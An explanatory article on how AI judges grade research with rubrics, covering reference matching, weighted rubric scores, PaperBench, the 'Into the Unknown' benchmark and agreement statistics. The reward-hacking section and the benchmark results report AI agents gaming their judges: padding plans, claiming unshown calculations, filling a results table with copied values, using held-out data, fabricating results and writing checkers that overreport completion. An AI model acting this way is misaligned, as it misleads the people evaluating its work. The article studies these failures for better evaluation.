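# AI judges that grade research by rubric, and models that learn to satisfy their own judge

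## How research is graded when there is no answer key

A rubric is a list of criteria that good work must meet. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement, where a rubric turns one assessor's unspoken sense of quality into standards that another assessor can apply. AI researchers now use rubrics to grade the output of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The grading is usually done by a second language model, called a judge, although some papers say "grader" or "verifier".

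For years developers measured language models mainly on tasks with an answer key, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. Research seldom has an answer key. Language models now draft research plans, write long reports from web searches and, in some experiments, produce whole papers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that a research plan has no correct version to compare against, and that one question can have many valid plans. Expert reviewers can tell a good plan from a bad one, but they cannot read as many plans as training a model requires. Nobody yet knows the answers to open scientific problems, which are the subject of *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

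### An example

In a fictional case, a researcher asks a language model to find out whether air filters in primary-school classrooms reduce the number of days that pupils miss through illness. Twenty schools will take part for one winter. The budget covers one filter unit per classroom and no extra staff.

The reference is a published study on the question. Researchers randomly chose ten of twenty schools, put filters in their classrooms, left the other ten schools as they were, and counted absences until spring. Absences were 12% lower in the schools with filters.

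The model instead proposes giving every classroom a unit and comparing each classroom with itself. The unit runs for four weeks with its filter inside and four weeks without it, making the same noise either way. A coin toss decides which comes first, and nobody in the room knows whether the filter is in. The researchers take absences from the school registers and ignore the first week after each switch, because a pupil who caught a cold before the switch may still be at home after it.

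The design is sound, but the plan contains no estimate of whether twenty schools are enough to detect an effect of plausible size. It also calls for a nurse to swab pupils every week, which the budget rules out.

### Reference matching

Reference matching means grading an output by comparing it with a known correct answer or result. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to a question. How hard this is depends on what that set looks like, so graders have developed several forms of matching.

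**Exact match.** If a question has only one correct answer, a program can compare the response with it character by character. For some questions with many correct answers, such as those answered with an algebraic expression, a program can instead apply rules to check that two expressions are equivalent. Exact match would fail the air-filter plan, and it would also fail the published study's own design if someone reworded it.

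**Text overlap.** A program can count the words or phrases that two texts share. The air-filter plan shares "classroom" and "absences" with the reference but doesn't mention treated and untreated schools, as the reference does. A worse plan that used all the published study's vocabulary but left out randomisation would score higher. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of earlier tests of AI research agents, that measuring a report's overlap with a published review mainly rewards replicating the review.

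A correct answer can be phrased in more ways than any program can list, so a language model can compare the response with a reference answer and decide whether they mean the same thing. This works very well when a question has one answer. Chandak and colleagues compared several graders with a rule-based check of answers to difficult problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, on which 1 is perfect. A small model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the reference answer. DeepSeek v3, which is about four hundred times larger, scored 0.98 with the reference but only 0.72 without it.

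The result holds only when a question is specific enough that a reader could infer the one correct answer, or a paraphrase of it. The air-filter goal isn't that specific. A judge asked whether switching filters on and off within classrooms is equivalent to assigning them to schools at random must say no, because the designs differ, and the plan fails for that difference alone. Chandak and colleagues concede that matching an answer to a reference is not always easier than checking it directly. In their example, a task calls for any graph (a set of points joined by lines) that contains a closed loop. Looking for a loop is simpler than working out whether the graph has the same structure as a reference graph.

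A checker with a numerical target might accept any result within two points of the published 12% drop in absences. If someone carries out the plan and finds an 8% drop, the checker marks the work wrong. The work may still be sound, because the plan measured the effect of a few weeks of filtered air, the published study measured a whole winter, and chance affects both figures. A careless study could also get 12% by luck and pass.

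Researchers who want to keep reference matching can write questions that suit it. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for the Olympiad half of a science benchmark from OpenAI. Each answer is a number, an algebraic expression or a short phrase such as "RNA polymerase elongation rate", and a judge compares the model's answer with the right one. They acknowledge that easily checked questions tend to be less open-ended. The other half of the benchmark sets sub-problems from real research, and for these they used rubrics.

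### The same plan under a rubric

Rubrics vary in how finely they divide the work being graded. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Holistic rubrics give one overall mark, analytic rubrics score several dimensions of quality, and atomic rubrics reduce every criterion to a statement that is either true of the work or not. An atomic rubric for the air-filter goal might have five criteria.

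| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on the plan | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares filtered classrooms with classrooms that differ only in filtration | +5 | met | 5 |
| Decides by chance which classrooms get filtered air, or when | +4 | met | 4 |
| Takes absences from records and not from memory | +3 | met | 3 |
| Estimates whether twenty schools are enough to detect a plausible effect | +3 | not met | 0 |
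| Needs money or staff beyond the stated budget | −2 | met | −2 |

The last criterion is negative: it describes a fault, and a plan that meets it loses points. The usual score, which *ExecRubrics* (2026) sets out in general form, adds up the weights of the criteria that the work meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ (positive wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. The plan gets (5 + 4 + 3 + 0 − 2) ÷ (5 + 4 + 3 + 3), which is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67.

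Sharma and colleagues use the same formula but add a third verdict, "partially satisfied", for which m is 0.5. If the plan had promised to check the number of schools but given no estimate, a judge might award 1.5 of the 3 points, and the score would rise to 11.5 ÷ 15, or 0.77.

Unlike any form of matching, a rubric can give full marks to different designs. The criterion on chance, for example, accepts either a coin toss for each classroom or a lottery among schools. A plan with faults still gets credit for what it does well, and anyone can see from the verdicts that it lost points for the missing estimate and the unaffordable nurse. *ExecRubrics* considers these visible reasons the main advantage over a judge that returns only a number. In the research half of *FrontierScience*, rubrics also award points for intermediate steps of the reasoning, so a solver who goes wrong at the end can still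 earn points.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the criteria, and whatever they leave out goes unmarked. None of the five criteria above covers colds that carry over from one block of weeks to the next, so a plan that ignored the problem would score as well as the plan that dealt with it. Somebody also has to choose the weights. With −5 instead of −2 on the budget, the same plan would drop to 7 ÷ 15, or 0.47. Small choices matter most near a pass mark. *FrontierScience* counts seven points out of ten as a success, so the air-filter plan would fail at 0.67 and pass at 0.77, and half credit on one criterion would decide which.

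The judge must also interpret the rubric's wording. In the published study, the comparison classrooms had no humming unit, so a strict judge would say the classrooms did not "differ only in filtration", while a lenient one would say they did. Five points depend on that reading. Wang and colleagues, writing about *FrontierScience*, accept that a rubric is less objective than checking a single number or expression and that its reliability depends on the judge. They sent each research problem to at least two independent reviewers and each Olympiad problem to at least one, partly because they considered rubrics less precise.

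### Criteria with a known answer

Rubric grading and reference matching often mix in practice, because a criterion can itself check for a known result. In *FrontierScience*, several criteria for a physics problem about waves in a plasma award a point for deriving a particular equation. Each of these criteria compares the answer with a known result, and the rubric only adds up the points. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers, similarly has "Result Match" criteria alongside others that give credit for working code.

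*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a more general version, in which a model writes the rubric with a source text at hand. If a criterion has a definite answer, the model copies or infers it from the source and stores it as a phrase or a single sentence in a field named "gold". Otherwise, the model leaves the field empty. The judge checks the candidate's answer against the gold answer where there is one. For the air-filter goal, the criterion "names the route of infection that a filter can interrupt" would have the gold answer "through the air", while "decides by chance" would have none.

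In another mixed arrangement, only the judge sees a complete reference solution. The judge in *PaperGym* reads the research question, a reference answer and the rubric, then answers yes or no on each criterion. Researchers call such material privileged information. It is meant to make grading easier than writing, so that even a modest model can grade usefully. It may also bring back some of the problems with reference matching, because a judge that sees one solution could come to treat departures from it as mistakes.

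The quality of the reference also matters. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, scores reports by comparing them with reference reports on qualities such as comprehensiveness and insight. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the references as expert reports, but Sharma and colleagues describe them as the output of a language model. They object that language models then produce both the reports and the standard for grading them, with little human oversight of either.

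### Who writes the criteria

*ResearchRubrics* shows how much labour a rubric takes when people write all of it. The benchmark, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, took more than 2,800 hours of human work. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each prompt. The prompts imitate what users ask of deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web and write long reports. The writers took ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming. The nine subject areas include AI, historical analysis, consumer questions and creative writing, so much of the benchmark is unlike scientific research.

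For each prompt, one person drafted the prompt and its criteria, a second gave feedback until the two agreed on a version, and a third independently reviewed the result and made final adjustments. The criteria cover what the prompt explicitly asks for, what an informed reader would expect without asking, synthesis of sources, use of references, clarity, and how well the report follows instructions. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. A report is inadequate if it misses a positive one or commits the fault described in a negative one. Criteria with smaller weights are optional and separate a strong report from a sufficient one.

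Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing and evaluating tasks and who worked only in familiar subject areas, but who are not necessarily specialists in the topic of each prompt. Sharma and colleagues also kept language models out of the drafting, arguing that people who only review a model's draft may stay anchored to it.

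Some projects have used specialists, although they are harder to recruit. The research problems in *FrontierScience* came from 45 scientists, including doctoral candidates and professors, who each wrote a problem and its rubric based on their own work. For PaperBench, one of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists stated the conditions that a follow-up to their own paper had to meet, an AI agent drafted the rubric from those conditions, and the scientists corrected it, making 112 edits across 15 problems.

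The cheapest way to produce rubrics is to have a language model write them from published papers, which also yields more than a panel of experts could write. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract a research goal and a rubric from each of thousands of papers. *PaperGym* does the same for 20,000. ResearchQA draws criteria from survey and review articles and adds others from a model's own knowledge. It covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with seven or eight criteria each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*.

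Researchers disagree about whether such rubrics are good enough. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models working without examples or source material write sensible but generic criteria, with too little detail and only moderate resemblance to human ones. Resemblance was also a poor guide to usefulness. A model trained on human rubrics reproduced their wording closely, but its rubrics were less useful for grading than those of a model that looked up relevant material first. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase their human-written criteria, agreement between an AI judge and human graders fell sharply. For one agent's reports, it dropped from 0.76 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by a few points.

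Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Rubricon*. Their system has a model write several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates strong responses from weak ones, then adds criteria it missed and removes shallow ones. On five benchmarks, the resulting scores agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best rival method. This comparison with other automatic methods doesn't show how far the rubrics still fall short of the experts' own. It does suggest that selecting and pruning rubrics matters more than wording them elaborately, which fits what Sharma and colleagues saw.

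When a model draws both the question and the rubric from the same passages of a paper, some criteria merely repeat the question. For the air-filter goal, "Studies absences in primary schools" would be such a criterion, and a plan could meet it by copying out the task. *PaperGym* reports that between 11.9% and 34.1% of criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. Wang and colleagues, who developed *PaperGym* and measured these shares themselves, reduced the figure to 3.7% by building questions from a paper's goal and background, and reference answers from its method and experiments.

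### When a rubric follows one paper's route

A paper records one way of answering its question. A model that writes a rubric from the fictional school study might well require that the plan "assigns whole schools at random", where the rubric above has "decides by chance". The air-filter plan would then lose four points and fall from 0.67 to 0.40 for a choice that is not a fault. This is the same problem as in reference matching, but harder to notice. Real rubrics contain such items. One from Goel and colleagues requires a "trial-and-error methodology" for improving the instructions that tell language models how to use software tools. The research goal includes making updates based on experience with the tools, but it does not mention imitating human trial and error. Another team might have found a good solution without it.

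In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. For each type, they identified the analytical questions that recur across the reports. A single report typically addressed only 54% of its type's questions. They then graded ten AI agents twice, once on all the questions for the type and once on only those in the report the task came from. The narrower rubric raised scores by 10.5 points out of 100 and changed the agents' ranking. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

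Part of this is due to the length of the lists and the mix of questions in them. Any shorter list makes a ranking less stable, and individual reports lean towards common questions, which agents answer better. To account for length, the study used random lists of the same length, which raised scores by 1.2 points and gave a tau of 0.81. Random lists that also matched the mix of common and rare questions raised scores by 5.6 points and gave a tau of 0.74. Length and mix therefore leave roughly half of the rise unexplained. The researchers suggest that a task written from a report tends to elicit the analyses that the report emphasises, but they did not isolate this cause.

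Pooling sources improves coverage. Three reports covered 79% of the questions for a type, and ten covered 96%. It is uncertain how far these figures apply to science, because the study removed questions from a finished rubric instead of writing new rubrics from single reports, and because financial reports follow conventions that scientific papers may not share. Pooling also requires comparable documents. A review article provides something similar in fields mature enough to have one, but a new research question may have only one relevant paper, or none.

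### Policy, reward and reward hacking

Developers can also use rubric scores to train a model, through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces several outputs for the same task. A second model, the training judge, gives each output a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *PaperGym* the policy writes eight plans for each research question, and the program compares each plan's reward with the average of the eight. If the air-filter plan scored 0.67 in a group with an average of 0.50, training would push the policy slightly towards plans of that kind, and many such adjustments would change how it plans.

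The training program has access only to the reward, not to the quality of a plan, so a policy can raise its reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two simple ways a rubric can allow it: omitting an essential criterion leaves a factual error unchecked, and a vague criterion lets a wrong answer pass. The air-filter rubric has both flaws. The policy would lose no reward by dropping the precaution about lingering colds, and it might satisfy a lenient judge on the number of schools by writing "calculations confirm that twenty schools are sufficient" without showing any calculation. This requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever happened to score well. Length alone can also raise the reward. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer in early training runs, which they attributed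 to longer plans having a better chance of touching on more criteria and to AI judges' known preference for long answers. In response, they set a strict limit on the length of the final plan.

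## How an AI judge applies a rubric to a piece of research

A research plan is short enough for a judge to read all at once. Finished research comes with code, data and experiment records, so someone has to decide which of these the judge looks at for each criterion. Two benchmarks have handled this differently. PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, grades attempts to replicate existing papers. *Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, grades new papers on unsolved problems.

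### From submission to verdict in PaperBench

PaperBench gives an AI agent, called the candidate, a machine-learning paper from a 2024 conference and clarifications from the paper's authors. The candidate must write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's results. It may search the web but may not use the authors' code. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs for using forbidden sources. The benchmark covers 20 papers, whose rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. Starace and colleagues hid the rubrics so that candidates couldn't tailor their work to the criteria. The candidate has to work out from the paper what needs replicating.

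Every submission must include a script that runs all the experiments. Before grading, the benchmark's software copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs the script again. The judge sees only the result files that changed after this second run began, so a candidate gains nothing by typing plausible figures into a results file beforehand.

Each criterion belongs to one of three types. The judge always sees the submission's documentation and the script, and the type determines what else it sees. The counts are totals for the 20 rubrics.

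| Type | What the judge must decide | Further evidence | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the source code contains a correct implementation | Source code | 3,674 |
| Execution | Whether running the script carried out this step | Source code, log of the second run | 4,076 |
| Result Match | Whether the results agree with the paper's | Log of the second run, files it produced | 566 |

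Only Result Match criteria test replication directly, and they make up about 7% of the total. Starace and colleagues added the other types to give credit for partial progress. They could not rely on Code Development alone, because in practice nobody can fully verify code without running it. The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a Result Match criterion, so a program that printed a hard-coded number during the second run could pass. The judge could notice this only when grading the other two types.

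The judge, SimpleJudge, is OpenAI's o3-mini model following a fixed procedure. It grades each criterion separately. For each one, the software shows the model the original paper, the clarifications, the criteria just before it in the rubric, and the relevant files. If the files don't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the model ranks them by relevance and reads only the top ten. The model then writes down what a correct submission would contain, describes what it finds, and gives a score of 1 or 0.

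The ranking step could cause errors in grading large submissions, because the model ranks the files from their names and folders before reading them. If the code that satisfies a criterion is in a file with an uninformative name, the judge may never see it and may mark the criterion as failed.

### Adding up the tree

PaperBench arranges its criteria as a tree. The root is the whole replication, which splits into main parts, and these split again until each end point, or leaf, is specific enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only the leaves. Each item is weighted by its importance relative to the other items under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores.

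A small tree of this kind could grade an attempt to replicate the fictional school study from its attendance registers. Weights are in brackets.

| Branch | Leaf | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation (1) | Code leaves out weekends and holidays (1) | Code Development | pass |
| | Code links each pupil to a school (1) | Code Development | pass |
| Main comparison (3) | Code compares absences in schools with and without filters (1) | Code Development | pass |
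| | The script made the comparison for all twenty schools (1) | Execution | pass |
| | Absences are about 12% lower with filters (2) | Result Match | fail |
| Comparison by age (1) | Code repeats the comparison for each year group (1) | Code Development | fail |
| | The script ran these comparisons (1) | Execution | fail |

Data preparation scores 1, the main comparison scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and the comparison by age scores 0. The root score is therefore (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.5.

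The candidate passed four of the seven leaves, or 57%, but its score is 50% because a leaf's influence also depends on the weights above it. The failed result alone is worth 3/5 × 2/4, or 30% of the total. Adding leaves to a branch doesn't increase the branch's weight. This matters in PaperBench because its rubrics range from 69 leaves to 1,963, and 1,815 of the leaves in the longest are Execution criteria. The final score averages the papers' scores, so the longest rubric has no more influence than the shortest.

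### Grading a problem that nobody has solved

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues worked with ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. One follow-up is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the task. It must return a new paper, the code behind it, and logs of its experiments. It has no time limit, and the software restarts it up to five times to improve its work.

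The judge works from the scientists' conditions, which took some revision to make precise. For a problem about choosing which measurements to take next, the first draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. In the final version, the best outcome is a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five. A function counts only if the new method matches the final accuracy of two older methods with at most half the measurements.

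The task description discloses all the conditions to the agent. An agent working on an open problem can't find its targets in an existing paper, as a PaperBench candidate can. Lee and colleagues wanted the difficulty to be in doing the research, not in guessing what the scientist expected. But an agent that knows the conditions may check its work for what a judge might look at and neglect the substance. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed that its figures existed and its cross-references worked, then wrote that it had "verified completeness at every level a judge could check". The paper still lacked a mathematical derivation that the task required.

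An agentic judge can open files, run code or search before it decides. *Into the Unknown* uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as its agentic judge, running in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The judge has access to the paper, code and logs under review, and it applies three tests. Integrity requires that the work be free of fabrication and unverifiable claims. Among other conditions, every number in the paper must trace back to a log. Completeness is whether the agent delivered everything the task required, and sufficiency is whether the work reached the scientist's standard.

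Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions passed all three tests, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows how many submissions passed each test when Lee and colleagues required them to meet every criterion, and when they required only 90%.

| Test | Passed, all criteria required | Passed, 90% required |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
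| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |

The lower threshold matters a lot for completeness and sufficiency, where some submissions came close. It matters much less for integrity, which 104 submissions still failed. Six of the nine agents had no submission that passed integrity at either threshold, so strict grading cannot be the main reason for their failures. A failure on integrity doesn't prove that an agent set out to deceive. In their notes on one run, the researchers wrote that the record shows the agent substituted an easier calculation for the required one, but does not establish deception.

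The results cover only research that an agent can do entirely on a computer. The judge was also the same model as the highest-scoring agent, although Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the scientists' criticisms.

### What the paper alone would not reveal

A text-only judge reads only the paper. Lee and colleagues did not test one on these submissions, so any claim about what it would have missed is an inference from the kinds of failure they recorded. A submission could have several kinds of failure.

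The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In a study of colour perception, the agent GLM-5.3 had to calculate the variance inflation factor, which measures how much overlap between variables increases the uncertainty in each one's estimated effect. The correct formula is 1 ÷ (1 − R²), and the agent marked it as passed in its own checklist, but its code computed 1 ÷ R². If R² is 0.9, the right answer is 10 and the code gives 1.1. A judge without the code could catch this only if the paper also reported R².

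In 85 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 submissions falsely claimed that work was finished. One agent, working on a quantum simulation, skipped some of its most computationally demanding runs because it reasoned that they must give the same results as runs it already had. It then edited the program that builds the results table so that it filled in the missing values from the earlier runs. The agent recorded this in its log of attempts, but the table doesn't distinguish copied values from measured ones. In another 23 submissions, agents used held-out data, which researchers reserve for the final test, while still developing their methods. A text-only judge would know this only if the agent admitted it.

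The most common failure was inadequate files or records outside the paper, which affected 128 submissions. The required material included logs of individual training runs and plans that the agent had to write before its experiments.

A text-only judge would be more likely to catch other faults. It could detect inadequate analysis or explanation, which affected 104 submissions, and could probably judge many of the 63 failures on literature and originality. It could also detect work on a smaller scale than the task required, if the paper reported its scale accurately. But a paper can avoid all these faults and still describe experiments that never took place. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

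A judge with access to the files won't necessarily use them well. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a completeness checker that took its list of runs from the launch program instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned runs were missing. A judge that trusted this output would repeat the mistake, and to catch it a judge would have to compare the plan with the logs. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found overconfident checking in 58.

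### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A judge can grade each criterion in a separate call to the model, as SimpleJudge does, or read the whole rubric and return all the verdicts together. The second method takes less computation because the model reads the submission only once, but it can change the verdicts. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using 57 rules, simplified from a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Six judge models decided whether each of 500 chat exchanges broke the rules.

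In one exchange, a chatbot said that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and almost all the shifts were towards leniency when the judge was given the full set. The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same call, so the shifts came from how they applied individual rules, not from losing track of their findings.

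Liao and colleagues also measured the effect on overall verdicts. They called a judge inconsistent on an exchange if its verdict on the full set of rules differed from the most severe of its verdicts on the individual rules. Inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

Part of that rise may occur because separate calls give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If each call wrongly found a violation 2% of the time, independently of the others, checking 57 rules would produce at least one false alarm in about 68% of exchanges (1 − 0.98⁵⁷), even if the judge read every rule the same way in both settings. The comparison of individual rules avoids this problem and is better evidence of leniency. Neither comparison shows which verdict is right, because the exchanges have no agreed answers. Many of the large shifts were on rules of style, such as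 "Be warm", which a judge may apply too strictly when it considers nothing else.

It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to research, because the study used rules that a chatbot might break, while research rubrics mostly list things that good work should contain. Liao and colleagues do cite an earlier study of rubric grading by Pan and colleagues, in which separate calls gave better results.

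PaperBench's SimpleJudge grades each criterion in a separate call, but it shows the model some of the preceding criteria for context, with an instruction not to grade them. Lee and colleagues define their judge in *Into the Unknown* as taking a submission and an entire rubric and returning answers to every question. If this judge was lenient in the same way, it would have missed some violations, and the true number of integrity failures would be higher than 114.

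When Liao and colleagues made judges give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, inconsistency fell in three models and rose in two. Training worked better. Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to agree with its own separate verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules also helped, and rubric writers can do this even if they can't retrain the judge. The two best rewritten versions stated which rules took priority and where exceptions applied. They made about a fifth of exchanges newly consistent and 4% newly inconsistent.

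### Pass-or-fail and graded verdicts

In PaperBench, the judge marks each leaf criterion in the rubric pass or fail, so partial credit comes only from averaging those marks. *Into the Unknown* lets the judge choose from more than two ratings for a criterion, but counts only the highest as a pass. With either method, no one has to decide how much a half-met criterion is worth.

Intermediate verdicts carry more information, but only if the judge applies them reliably. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) tested judges on instructions with several constraints and found that those with strong overall results were not always equally good at detecting the rarer "partial" and "no" cases. That weakness would be serious in research grading, where a judge may see many sound passages for every fabricated result. *Rulers* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that when judges grade on a scale, their boundaries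 between grades may also not match those of human graders.

Starace and colleagues tried graded verdicts to save money. They cut a rubric off at its third level, merged everything below into single items, and had the judge score each item between 0 and 1. On one submission, grading cost a tenth as much and the total score stayed close to the one from the full rubric. The method performed badly in some cases, and they describe the work as preliminary. The experiment changed two things at once, because the judge used a finer scale and also assessed several requirements together.

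### Averaging or requiring every criterion

An average measures how much of a task a candidate has done, so it suits a benchmark of partial progress such as PaperBench. It also lets strengths make up for faults. If 50 criteria have equal weight and a paper fails only the criterion that forbids invented data, it scores 98%. *Into the Unknown* would rightly reject that paper, because the other 49 verdicts are of little use to a reader who cannot trust the data.

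One drawback of requiring a submission to meet every criterion is that it hides differences between agents when nearly all of them fail. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GLM-5.3 produced a submission that passed all three tests, but GPT-6 Astra's submissions met 97.8% of the integrity criteria and 83.6% of the others, compared with 54.4% and 44.3% for GLM-5.3's.

The strict rule also magnifies some of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge grades a flawless submission and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing it on each of 50 criteria. The submission passes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the judge rejects roughly four in ten flawless submissions. The same errors would lower an average score by only about one percentage point. Wrongly passing a criterion does less harm under the strict rule, because a submission with several faults passes only if the judge misses all of them. The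 strict rule therefore protects well against bad work, but a score of zero gives little information about how close the work came to passing.

### Repeated grading and its cost

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same work. Lee and colleagues had their judge grade each submission four times and counted a criterion as met only if at least three runs passed it. This rule is stricter than a single run on borderline cases. If the judge would pass a criterion half the time, the chance of three or more passes in four independent runs is 31%. If it would pass the criterion 90% of the time, the chance is 95%.

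In a separate check, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of 52 submissions the same overall grade in all four runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers tried as an alternative, was more consistent on individual criteria but gave only 57.7% the same overall grade. When a submission must meet every criterion to pass, a changed judgment on one of them can reverse the result. Repeated grading reduces this chance variation, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time.

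Making more calls to the model also costs more. PaperBench averages 416 criteria per paper, and Starace and colleagues estimated that grading one submission with o3-mini cost about $66, or 16 cents per criterion, at March 2025 prices. Grading with o1, another OpenAI model, would have cost $830, and o1 agreed with human graders only slightly better on JudgeEval, their test set for judges. They estimated that an expert would take 12 hours and cost $1,200. Skipping the second run and grading only the Code Development criteria cut the cost to about $10. But when o1 was the candidate, its scores on this cheaper version correlated at only 0.48 with its full scores.

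For *Into the Unknown*, judging took 63 hours in total, or about 28 minutes per submission. The agents took more than 14 hours on average to produce each submission, so grading added little to the time a benchmark run takes. Training requires more grading, because the judge must repeatedly score several attempts at every task. Grading a group of eight attempts, the number *PaperGym* uses, would cost $528 at $66 per attempt.

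## Measuring whether the judge agrees with human experts

To check whether they can trust a judge, researchers have human experts grade some of the same work and compare the results. What they learn depends on what they compare. If the judge and an expert both find that the air-filter plan decides by chance which classrooms get filtered air, the judge has applied that criterion correctly. Their agreement doesn't show whether the rubric covers everything the expert cares about, such as the lingering colds that the example's rubric left out, or whether the expert would consider 0.67 a fair score for the whole plan. A judge can apply every criterion correctly even if the rubric misses the main problem. A judge's total score can also match an expert's overall verdict when many of its verdicts on individual criteria are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

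### Agreement on a hundred criteria

Suppose that a judge and an expert each decide whether some research meets 100 criteria.

| | Expert: met | Expert: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Judge: unmet | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert agree, here (75 + 10) ÷ 100, or 85%. A judge that marked every criterion as met without reading anything would still agree with the expert on 80%.

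Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The calculation starts with how often the two would agree if each kept the same proportions of "met" and "unmet" but assigned them at random. The judge marks 85% of criteria as met and the expert 80%, so both would say "met" on 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, and both would say "unmet" on 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

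κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge that marks everything as met scores 0.

Precision and recall measure agreement on one kind of verdict at a time, and in research grading the failures often matter most. Taking the expert's verdicts as the truth, recall is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and precision is the share of the judge's reported failures that are real. If the expert finds 20 failures and the judge reports 15, of which 10 are real, recall is 10 out of 20, or 50%, and precision is 10 out of 15, or 67%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.57 in this example.

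The same calculation for "met" verdicts gives a precision of 88%, a recall of 94% and an F1 of 0.91, so a judge can have a high F1 for "met" verdicts and still miss half of the failures. The F1 for the same set of verdicts is either 0.57 or 0.91, depending on what the judge is supposed to detect. Some researchers report the average, which here is 0.74.

Agreement also depends on the base rate, which is how common failures are in the graded work. Suppose the same judge grades better research, in which only 5 of every 100 criteria are unmet. It still misses half of the failures and wrongly fails one in sixteen of the met criteria. Raw agreement rises to 92% and kappa falls to 0.33, although the judge's error rates have not changed.

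Because total scores are numbers, researchers can compare them using correlations. A rank correlation measures how similarly two graders order the same submissions. If an expert ranks five plans A, B, C, D, E and the judge swaps B and C, nine of the ten pairs of plans are in the same order and one is reversed. Kendall's tau is therefore (9 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.8. Spearman's rho, which uses the distance between each plan's two positions, is 0.9. Pearson's r uses the scores instead of the ranks and measures how closely the two graders' scores follow a straight line. None of these correlations would change if the judge gave every plan 20 extra points, although poor plans could then pass.

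### Verdicts on individual criteria

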